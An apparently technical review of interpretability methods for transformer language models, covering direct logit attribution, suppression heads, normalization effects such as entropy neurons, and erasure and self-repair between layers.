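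The 53 largest contributions add up to 90 percent of the net score, but this doesn't mean that the rest are small together. If the positive total is 21 times the net, then 90 percent of the net is only 4.3 percent of the positive total. The other 46,027 components still push the logit up by about 20 times the net and down by about the same amount.

Oskin also varied the 90 percent threshold. In five models, lowering it to 80 percent multiplied the count by 0.75 to 0.82, and raising it to 99 percent multiplied the count by 1.16 to 1.25. The finding therefore doesn't depend on choosing exactly 90 percent. These results are weaker evidence that the remaining components don't matter, because even 99 percent of the net is less than 5 percent of the total upward contribution.

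These counts also depend on how the components are grouped, although signed shares just add when components are combined. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of channels, the median fell from 53 components to 24, and attention's part of the set rose from 27 to 45 percent.

In one of the five successful training runs of this model, a few constant contributions distorted the net total. Four attention channels near the bottom of the network wrote almost the same large vectors at every position. The count for the net total was one or two components, and the net was negative in 39 percent of one set of test cases, although the model was as confident as those from the other four runs. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count returned to 94 and the net was negative in only 3 percent of cases. Mean subtraction, which the previous section used to change the question, was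 necessary here to get a usable total.

### Does keeping the sign find better components?

Oskin compared choosing which components to remove by signed contribution, by absolute contribution, and by how strongly the component was active. Oskin scored each method by specificity, which is the drop in the target's logit divided by the average absolute change in all the other logits.

| Ranking used | Specificity, 4 removed | Specificity, 16 removed | Specificity, 64 removed |
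|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking was the most specific at every size. The absolute ranking includes components like MLP D, and removing those can raise the target's logit. The activation ranking selects components with large outputs, and removing those disturbs many tokens. With 64 components removed, the activation ranking did worse than the absolute ranking, although Oskin calls the absolute ranking the worst of the three.

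The comparison favours the signed ranking because a larger drop in the target's logit counts as a better result, and only the signed ranking selects components for that effect. It is good evidence that someone looking for the components that raise a token's logit should keep the signs, but it can't show whether the components that lower the logit also have a function.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, kept the sign for a different purpose. They hid a fact in a long text and asked a question the model could answer only by understanding the fact, not by copying a word from it. Each head's score was its contribution to the answer's logit from the tokens of the hidden fact, minus its contribution from the rest of the text, adjusted for length. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B cut a measure of overlap with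 the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the heads with the most negative scores left the overlap near its original level, even though these heads made large contributions too.

So the size of a contribution was a poor guide to which heads retrieve the fact. Gema and colleagues interpret a negative score here as a sign that a head raises the answer's logit using other parts of the text. But a head can also get a negative score by reading the hidden fact and lowering the answer's logit. Disabling either kind of head could leave the answers intact, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

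### Is the opposing push a mechanism?

Oskin argues that a large opposing mass is mostly a by-product, rather than a sign that models have machinery for ruling tokens out. On this account, much of what a layer adds to the residual stream carries and reorganizes information for later layers. Those vectors also push every token's logit up or down a little, but this has no bearing on the prediction. Oskin fitted one linear map per layer and found that these fixed maps accounted for about 74 percent of what a typical layer adds, whatever the model was about to predict.

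Chance alone can also produce a lot of cancellation. If 46,080 components each contributed +1 or −1 at random, the absolute total would be 46,080, but the net total would typically be around 215, the square root of 46,080. The absolute total would be more than 200 times the net, compared with 41 times in Oskin's model. A high ratio alone is therefore not evidence of suppression.

To test for suppression directly, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of text positions for each of six models. Both positions in a pair follow the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicts a different next token at each because of something earlier in the text. If the model has components that rule out the token it predicts at the other position, that token should receive more downward push than other tokens do.

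Oskin compared the losing token with a competitor drawn from the model's top fifty candidates and with a random token from the vocabulary. These are the medians for four of the models:

| Model | Negative ÷ positive mass: losing token | Same, competitor | Same, random token | Logits gained by losing token when its 8 strongest opponents are removed | Same, competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
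| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The losing token and the competitor were nearly identical on both measures. The negative contributions were also no more concentrated than chance predicts. In GPT-2 small, 24 percent of the components accounted for 90 percent of the downward push, compared with 23 percent after Oskin shuffled the signs at random. In at least 95 percent of pairs, the losing token's net contribution was still positive. It lost because the winner's was larger, by a median of 3 to 5 logits. Part of the downward push (about half in GPT-2 small) was the same at every position, and subtracting this constant part didn't change the conclusions.

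But other researchers have found heads that do suppress tokens, including in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues gave the name "negative name movers" to the two heads they saw lowering the right name's logit in sentences about Mary and John. These are L10H7 and L11H10, labeled by layer and head number. They calculated what such a head would write if it attended only to a name, then reversed the sign of the output. The name was among the top five tokens 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head. They speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

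*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the text. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

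To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the direct effect removed)

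The result was 76.9 percent. This is a share of the head's effect on the model's probabilities over many texts, so it can't be compared with a share of one logit.

L10H7 improves the model's predictions overall, even though it has a negative share when the right answer is a name that appeared earlier. Copying "Mary" was correct in that sentence, but the head lowers the logits of copied tokens whether or not they are right. A negative share therefore doesn't mean that a component is harmful or broken. McDougall and colleagues warn that using attribution to find only positive components will miss heads like this one, and measuring shares of the positive total misses them too.

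Suppression can also appear as a positive share. In the Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin found heads that lower the logit of the repeated name, "John", when "Mary" is the right answer. A head that lowers John's logit by 3 and doesn't change Mary's contributes +3 to the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. Replacing the main suppressing head's output with an average cut the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model, and by 1.76 and 1.59 in two larger ones.

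Early in training, that head did almost nothing and the model preferred the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The average logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. This is unusually direct evidence that the head can reverse the preference, but the increase was only about 35 percent of the gap between the early and final models, so other components matter too.

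Studies of prompts containing negation give more mixed results. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that in just over 30 percent of examples, the tokens pushed down by the middle attention layers included words related to the answer the negation rules out, such as "Europeans" when that answer was "Europe". But the layers more often promoted a new answer than suppressed the old one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) restored the outputs of five heads in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to their values without the negation. This shifted the gap between the old and new answers by 21.4 percent back toward the old answer, compared with 2.1 percent for random sets of heads from the same layers.

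Suppression may also be less selective than it looks. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that heads thought to help models state facts by suppressing false statements in the prompt have only a limited ability to single out those statements. It suggests that the head L10H7 suppresses copying more generally.

### Why the two lines of evidence disagree

GPT-2 small appears in both lines of research, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Oskin's sample excludes the Pythia models because the method assumes that attention and MLP layers run in sequence, and Pythia runs them in parallel. The size of the components probably matters more. Oskin tested neurons and attention channels, while the studies that found suppression tested whole heads. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, or 0.14 percent of the model's components, so removing the eight most negative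 components removes at most an eighth of one head. A single suppressing head would also barely affect a measure of concentration given in whole percentages.

The texts also differ. Copy suppression happens only when the model is about to repeat a token from earlier in the text, and McDougall and colleagues found that 5 percent of the predictions accounted for half of L10H7's benefit to the model. Oskin didn't select for pairs in which the losing token had already appeared. If copy suppression was active in only a minority of the pairs, the medians could show no sign of it.

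The controls also differ in what they can detect. If two candidate tokens both appeared earlier, L10H7 may lower the logits of both. The losing token would then look no different from its competitor, even though the head was suppressing it. Oskin's comparison can detect suppression specific to the losing token, but not suppression that affects all copied candidates equally.

These differences seem large enough to reconcile the findings. Most of the opposing mass is probably not suppression, since it looks about the same for every plausible token and is spread over much of the model. A few heads do suppress tokens in particular situations, but they make up a tiny part of that mass. A better test would add each head's channels together, use only pairs where the losing token appeared earlier in the text, and compare that token with plausible tokens that hadn't appeared.

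### Scores that multiply by size

Some scores keep the sign of a contribution but give more weight to components with a large place in the residual stream. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose one for a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. A head's influence score is

S = Δ × C × α

Here Δ is the head's output projected onto the direction for "injection" minus the direction for "benign", with normalization ignored. C is the head's weight within its layer, and α is the layer's weight among all the layers. The weights depend on how close a component's vector z is to the state r that it helps to build:

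proximity = max(‖r‖₁ − ‖z − r‖₁, 0)

The notation ‖r‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of r's entries.

A simplified version with one weight per component shows how this changes the toy example. The final stream is (7, 1), and the proximities are 1 for the embedding, 4 for head A, 4 for MLP B, 1 for head C and 0 for MLP D. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 10, 40, 40, 10 and 0 percent. Head A's score is then 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and head C's is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Head A's score is eight times as large, although its contribution is only twice as large, because the size of a contribution affects the score through both Δ and the weight.

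MLP D scores zero because its vector points away from the rest of the stream and so gets no weight, even though it lowers the logit by 4. A component can still have a negative score if its vector is close enough to the stream, but this formula can give zero to the kind of opposing component an analyst might want to find. The scores also add up to 4.4 instead of 10, so they can't serve as shares of the logit.

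Bouger and colleagues take a total score near zero to mean that opposing influences cancelled out, but it could also mean that no heavily weighted head favoured either class by much. Their separate plots of the positive and negative sums are more informative. In the last layers, the push toward "injection" rose sharply on prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged as injections, while the push toward "benign" rose on injections that it missed.

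They then removed six heads at a time to compare the combined score with its two components, Δ and weight. The test set had 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. Among the heads that dominated in correctly detected injections, removing the six chosen by the combined score lost 257 correct detections, compared with 161 for those chosen by Δ alone and 117 for those chosen by weight alone. Among the heads that dominated in correctly recognized benign prompts, removing those chosen by Δ alone reduced the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 0.015, while the other two methods reduced it by 0.009. Removing the combined score's six heads lost only 9 correct benign labels out of roughly 20,000. Weighting by size helped in one of the two groups, which is weak evidence for preferring it to the plain signed contribution.

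## What do the normalization steps hide?

A logit is a sum of contributions only if σ, the final normalization scale, is treated as a constant, but σ depends on every component's output. Treating σ as fixed is fine when a share describes a single run, but using that share to predict the effect of removing the component can give the wrong answer, because removal can also change σ.

### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do

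Written out, the two kinds of normalization are:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/σ

Here μ is the mean of the entries, γ is the gain, β is the offset, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. LayerNorm's σ is the standard deviation of the entries instead of their root mean square. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that most of these steps are easy to handle. Subtracting the mean is linear, an analyst can multiply the gain into the unembedding, and the offset adds a constant to each token's logit. The remaining step, division by σ, is not linear.

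Direct logit attribution avoids this problem by keeping σ fixed at its value from the forward pass. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) does the same when it writes the logits as a sum over layers.

The fixed scale then cancels out of a share of the logit:

share of component i = (cᵢ · u / σ) / (z · u / σ) = (cᵢ · u) / (z · u)

An analyst could therefore skip the division and get the same percentages, unless the total includes a constant offset, which the model adds after dividing by σ. The division also affects averages over many predictions, because a contribution in logits is larger when σ is small. Gema and colleagues note that rescaling can't change the ranking of heads within one prediction, but it does change the size of their scores from one prediction to the next. According to Heimersheim, σ varies little between texts except at the first position and at end-of-text markers,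 where it tends to be much larger.

### Removing a component changes the scale for the rest

Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 4), the model divides it by its length, and the target's logit is the first coordinate of the result. The length is 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. (Dividing by the root mean square instead would only change the result by a constant factor.)

If one component wrote (0, 4), its contribution and share are both zero, because it wrote nothing in the direction used to compute the logit. But removing it leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, and the logit rises to 1.0. The component had lowered the logit by making the vector longer, since the model divides the other components' contributions by that length.

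If another component wrote (1, 0), its contribution is 0.2. Removing it leaves (2, 4), which has length 4.47, so the logit is 0.447. It has fallen by 0.153 instead of 0.2, because the shorter vector makes what remains count for more. With σ′ as the scale after the removal, the general rule is:

drop in logit = contribution − (sum of the other contributions) × (σ/σ′ − 1)

For (1, 0), the correction is 0.4 × (5/4.47 − 1), or 0.047. The error is large when removing a component changes the vector's length a lot and the other components contribute a large logit, because the new scale multiplies that logit.

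In the toy network from the earlier sections, the final stream is (7, 1) and the target's direction is (5, 15). The table shows how much the target's logit drops when we remove one component and recompute the final scale, leaving the other components' outputs unchanged. A negative drop means the logit rises.

| Component removed | Share of logit | Drop with σ fixed | Drop with σ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
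| Embedding | 10% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Head A | 60% | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| MLP B | 40% | 4.0 | −3.4 |
| Head C | 30% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| MLP D | −40% | −4.0 | −2.0 |

MLP B supplies 40 percent of the logit, but removing it raises the logit by 3.4. This happens because its vector, (4, 0), makes up much of the stream's length but lies along the axis that has little weight in the target's logit. Removing head A has the same effect as removing head C, even though A's share is twice as large, because either removal leaves a vector along the first axis and normalization keeps only a vector's direction. The two-dimensional example exaggerates these effects, since one component among hundreds usually accounts for much less of the stream's length.

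### How large is the error in GPT-2?

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap in GPT-2 small. For a final stream r, a head's output c and the unembedding matrix W, they compared:

direct effect = LN(r) · W − LN(r − c) · W

attribution = LN_cached(c) · W

"Cached" means that the normalization scale comes from the original run, while the direct effect uses a recomputed scale. They calculated both values for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

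| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary fine-tuning is a control for the extra training that the third model also received. The first two intervals overlap so much that the rise from 49 to 58 percent may be noise. The zero follows from algebra, because the two formulas are identical when the scale is constant.

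An error of 49 percent is large, but it is a ratio of two averages, so a minority of cases with big errors could account for most of it. Some of the error may also not matter for the predictions. A 1 percent change in σ changes a GPT-2 logit of −78 by about 0.8. If the other tokens' logits are similar, they all shift by about the same amount and the probabilities hardly change. Repeating the measurement on logit differences would show how much of the error concerns the model's choice between tokens.

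To build the third model, Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with its average value, one normalization layer at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement. The gradual schedule was necessary: Heimersheim had found that fixing every scale at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair. The finished model's loss on held-out web text was 3.08, against 3.01 for the fine-tuned control and 3.10 for the original. (Attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, did not become more accurate in the new model.)

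Heimersheim takes the success of an earlier version as evidence that fixing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. That inference seems too strong, because a model that can learn to do without a mechanism may have been using it before, and there is good evidence that GPT-2 does use its final normalization.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a few neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP layer that look useless to direct logit attribution. They write unusually large vectors, but those vectors barely change any token's logit relative to the others. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy.)

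Stolfo and colleagues split the unembedding into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the logits, and found that the strength drops to almost zero around the 755th. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the last dozen or so directions. Their output therefore has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

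The component that wrote (0, 4) in the two-dimensional example works the same way. Suppose there is a rival token whose logit is minus the first coordinate. With the component in place, the logits are 0.6 and −0.6, and the target has a probability of 77 percent. Without it, they are 1 and −1, and the probability is 88 percent. The component's share of the logit difference is zero, which is correct because it doesn't favour either token, but it lowers the target's probability by 11 percentage points.

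To test the account, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, once with the LayerNorm scale recomputed and once with it held fixed. They did this on 25,600 tokens for six entropy neurons and 100 random ones. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. They call the fixed-scale result the "direct effect", whereas Baroni and colleagues use that name for a result with the scale recomputed, so the direct effects in the two papers aren't comparable.

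One of these neurons has a large effect when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. The model becomes very sure of what comes next during the second copy. When they kept this neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second fell by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether such neurons help regulate copying from the prompt.

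The models without LayerNorm provide a strong check. Baroni and colleagues found the same three top confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 medium. In the original, setting all three to their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the version without LayerNorm, doing this changed neither the entropy nor the loss. The neurons still wrote large vectors into the ignored directions, but this had no effect because the model no longer divided by the length.

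That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Losing these neurons explains only part of the change. Disabling the top three in the fine-tuned GPT-2 small matched the entropy of the version without LayerNorm but still left a gap of about 0.06 in the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also found a similar group of neurons in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm instead of GPT-2's LayerNorm. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied directions instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions. Some of the directions lay largely in the part of the activation space that the unembedding ignores, and removing one of them changed the output's entropy far more than removing a random direction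 did. Most of that change disappeared when they held the RMSNorm scale fixed. Other directions in the ignored part had almost no effect on entropy, so a direction there doesn't necessarily regulate confidence.

### Why large removals call for the margin

Researchers often check an attribution by removing its top components together and measuring how far the target's logit falls. Oskin warns that the raw logit is a poor measure of the damage. Removing many components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every logit in the vocabulary changes.

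Suppose the target's logit is −78, its strongest rival's is −80, and a removal does nothing except multiply all logits by 1.1. They become −85.8 and −88. The target's logit has fallen by 7.8, which looks like severe damage, but its lead over the rival has grown slightly, from 2 to 2.2. Oskin therefore uses this margin, which reaches zero exactly at the point where the model's answer changes.

Oskin removed more and more components from four models and checked whether the raw logit and the margin moved in the same direction.

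| Model | Typical target logit | Disagreement, median removal size | Disagreement, worst removal size | Steps where removing more seemed to do less damage (raw logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | −77.8 | 39% | 45% | 4 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% | 0 |

By the margin, there were no steps in any of the four models where removing more components did less damage.

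The clearest failure was in the ratio of the real drop to the drop predicted by the removed contributions. A ratio of 1 means the two drops are equal. For GPT-2, the ratio in raw logits was negative, so removing components that supported the token appeared to help it. Oskin calls this an impossible value. A negative ratio makes no sense as a measure of damage, but it is arithmetically possible. In the toy network, for example, MLP B has a predicted drop of 4 and a real drop of −3.4, so its ratio is −0.85.

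Rescaling may not be the only cause of the negative ratio. Multiplying −78 by a number above 1 lowers it, so rescaling could raise it only if much of the −78 is a constant offset that the model adds after the division. Alternatively, the removed components may have been lowering every token's logit by the same amount. Oskin's predicted drop uses centred contributions, which exclude such a shift, but the raw logit includes it. The margin removes the shift whichever explanation is right.

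Rescaling still affects the margin. If all the logits double, the margin doubles and the probabilities change too. The strongest rival token can also change partway through a series of removals, so a change in the margin may not match the contributions to any single logit difference.

An analyst can measure how much of a result comes from the scale by rerunning the experiment with the scale frozen. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) did this for the final RMSNorm, and the effect it measured stayed positive in a Qwen2.5 model and negative in a Llama 3.2 model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) froze every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small and still identified the backup heads that respond when other heads are removed, so detecting them didn't depend on rescaling.

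### Softmax is a second normalization

The final normalization divides by a number that depends on all the components. Softmax then divides by a number that depends on all the logits, so splitting the probability into shares raises the same problem again.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their logits start out equal, so the target has a probability of 50 percent. Two identical heads then each add 2 to the target's logit. Either head alone would raise the probability to 88.1 percent, a gain of 38.1 points. Together they raise it to 98.2 percent, a gain of 48.2 points, which is less than the 76.2 points their separate gains add up to. If we add the heads one after the other, the first gets 38.1 points and the second gets 10.1, although each adds 2 to the logit in either order.

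*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides up the probability anyway, to detect answers that contradict the documents a model was given. It applies the logit lens after each attention and MLP layer, without the final LayerNorm, and credits each layer with the change in the target's probability. The embedding gets the starting value, and the final LayerNorm gets the model's actual probability minus the last reading. The terms add up to the actual probability because each reading is added in one term and subtracted in the next.

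Giving LayerNorm its own term shows its effect but not which components caused it. In the two-token version of the (3, 4) example, the unnormalized logits are 3 and −3, which give the target a probability of 99.8 percent. The actual probability is 76.9 percent, so LayerNorm's term is about −23 percentage points. Without the component that wrote (0, 4), the term would be about −12 points, so that component causes nearly half of the reduction even though its own term is zero.

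Within an attention layer, Lu and colleagues can't simply compute a probability for each head, because those numbers wouldn't add up to the layer's change. They use the heads' logit contributions to divide it instead. If Δz is a head's contribution to the target's logit and ΔP is the layer's change in probability, then:

head's part = ΔP × exp(Δz) / Σ exp(Δz of each head in the layer)

The method then divides each head's part among the tokens the head attended to, in proportion to its attention weights. Lu and colleagues chose exponentials because dividing in direct proportion to the contributions becomes unstable when their sum is close to zero, as the net total was in the previous section.

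The exponentials fix the instability but discard the sign of each head's contribution. Every head's weight is positive, so its part has the same sign as the layer's total. Suppose three heads contribute 2, −1 and −4 logits, and the layer lowers the target's probability by 10 points. The formula assigns 9.5 points of that drop to the first head, even though it is the only one that raised the target's logit. A head's part of the probability is therefore not good evidence about what that head did. Such scores can still be useful inputs for a detector, which only has to pick up patterns that go along with wrong answers. Lu and colleagues report that an unusually large LayerNorm term on numbers is one such pattern.

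*DeltaTrace* (2026) gives a rule that keeps the signs. It compares two sets of logits, and for each token i it takes the logarithmic mean of the token's two probabilities:

ℓᵢ = (p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ) / (log p₁ᵢ − log p₀ᵢ)

If τ is the sum of these means over all tokens, the change in the target's log-probability is exactly:

Δ log p = Δz of the target − Σ (ℓᵢ/τ) × Δzᵢ

Once both endpoints are known, the weights ℓᵢ/τ are constants, so the rule is linear in the logit changes. An analyst who has split those changes among components can therefore split the change in log-probability too, and a related formula does the same for the probability itself. In the example with two identical heads, each gets 24.1 points. The approach resembles holding σ fixed and has the same weakness. The weights come from a comparison in which both heads were present, so the shares don't measure the effect of removing one head,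 which would lower the probability by only 10.1 points.

Logits also remain informative when the model is nearly certain. Raising the target's logit by one increases its probability by up to about 25 percentage points when the model is undecided, but by less than 2 points when the probability is already 98 percent. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace the logit back through the network, but they test the result by deleting input tokens and measuring the change in probability. That test also picks up changes in confidence, which a good account of the target's logit doesn't have to predict.

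## What do later layers do to a contribution?

Even when the final normalization scale stays fixed, removing a component can change a logit by much more or much less than the component contributed, because later components read its output and may write something different without it. In the toy network, head A contributed 6, but removing it lowered the logit by only 3 because MLP D's contribution rose from −4 to −1.

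McGrath and colleagues use a one-line model to separate two ways this can happen. One component writes x, which normally equals the input u. A later component reads both and adds f(x, u):

y = x + f(x, u)

In erasure, the later component writes the opposite of whatever the first one wrote, so f = −x. In self-repair, f = 0 as long as x has its normal value, and f = u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases. The total effect of x is therefore zero, although its direct effect is u. With u = 6, the sums are:

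| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| x removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| x hidden from the later component only | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Erasure happens in the ordinary run and appears in the list of contributions as two large terms that cancel. Self-repair happens only after an intervention, so in the ordinary run the first component has a share of 100 percent and its backup has zero. Those shares correctly describe where the score came from, but a reader could wrongly infer from them that removing the first component would destroy the score.

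The usual measure of self-repair can't tell the two cases apart. Rushing and Nanda define it as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated component's contribution

Removing x gives a measured self-repair of 0 − (−6) = 6 in both columns. But in the erasure column, the later component has only stopped subtracting, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. An analyst can distinguish the cases by checking the later component's contribution in the ordinary run, which is −6 under erasure and 0 under self-repair. Erasure can also be partial. If a component contributes 1 and a later one contributes −0.7 in response, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3, and the measured self-repair is 0.7.

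### A head whose output disappears

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear away earlier outputs to free up space, because a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They tracked each component's output with a projection ratio:

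projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is the component's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present, and a ratio of 0 means nothing is left along its direction.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head L0H2's output stayed near 1 through layers 0 and 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Janiak and colleagues also used the same formula with a later head's output as *a*, so that a negative ratio means the later head's output opposes L0H2's. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios. Together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of L0H2's output, and between 70 and 113 percent in the middle half of cases.

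Something earlier could have caused both L0H2's output and the opposite vectors written by the six heads. To test whether the heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the erasing heads' value input, which determines what a head writes but not which tokens it attends to. All other components still received L0H2's output, as in the last row of the table above. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. The researchers estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in that layer depends on this path.

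The researchers used the same intervention to measure how much erasure affects logit contributions. They subtracted the erasing heads' output with L0H2 hidden from their normal output, then projected the remainder onto the difference between the model's top two tokens. Across 30 text samples, this projection correlated with L0H2's own contribution at −0.702. The fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads removed about 0.61 logits for every logit that L0H2 seemed to contribute. This is lower than the projection ratio of 90.7 percent, but the two figures needn't match, because the ratio describes the whole vector and a logit difference measures only one direction.

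Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. In one, something is in the cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Direct logit attribution attributes part of that difference to L0H2. But when the researchers ran L0H2 on 300 different samples of unrelated text instead, its contribution hardly changed. The same happened on the other three prompts, where the predicted tokens were "State" after a mention of a university in Michigan, a double underscore in Python code, and "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist". When they did this to the other heads with the largest contributions on these prompts, those contributions changed sharply.

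Giving L0H2 unrelated text tests whether its contribution depends on the prompt, while hiding L0H2 from the later heads tests whether they cancel it. If a head added the same amount to the logit for "bottom" on every prompt, the first test would not change its contribution, but the head would still raise that logit unless something cancelled it. Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions. That seems too strong if the erasing heads remove only 61 percent of its contribution on average. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that L0H2's contribution isn't a response to these prompts and that later heads remove much of it.

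The study covers one head in one small model, so it can't show how common the problem is. It recommends pairing direct logit attribution with activation patching and testing prompts with different correct answers, since averaging over those prompts can cancel spurious contributions.

### Layers that partly undo the layer before

Partial erasure seems to be common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. If two neighbouring vectors have equal length,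 a cosine of −0.2 gives a projection ratio of −0.2, which is much weaker erasure than that of L0H2.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was reacting to the first by scaling the first layer's output in the second layer's input from zero to double its normal size. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the second layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction, which looks like self-repair. They warn that such extreme settings put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

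The effect also varies a lot between directions around this average. The researchers approximated each layer's response as linear around its normal input and looked at the fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance. The layer cancelled some of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. An analyst therefore can't correct a logit share by discounting every layer's contribution by 20 percent. The correction depends on whether the next layer cancels the part of the output that favours the target token.

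Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it wasn't visible 5 percent of the way through training but had begun to appear by 21 percent. Much of the detailed work on individual heads uses GPT-2, so that work may understate how often neighbouring layers undo each other in other model families.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) includes the newer Qwen 3 models and compares each layer's contribution with the residual stream it is added to. That comparison can show that a layer opposes what has accumulated so far, but not which earlier output the layer is removing.

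### Removing whole layers

The studies that established self-repair date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now old. McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They computed each attention and MLP layer's centred contribution to the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and measured the change in the same logit.

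They expected removing a layer to lower the logit by at least as much as the layer had contributed, since removal can also disrupt later layers that depend on its output. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. Outside the late layers, a layer's contribution was only weakly correlated with the effect of removing it.

To find the cause, McGrath and colleagues recomputed all the contributions after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed, but those of many late MLP layers did. These MLPs normally often lower the logit of the model's top token, but they lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that supported the token.

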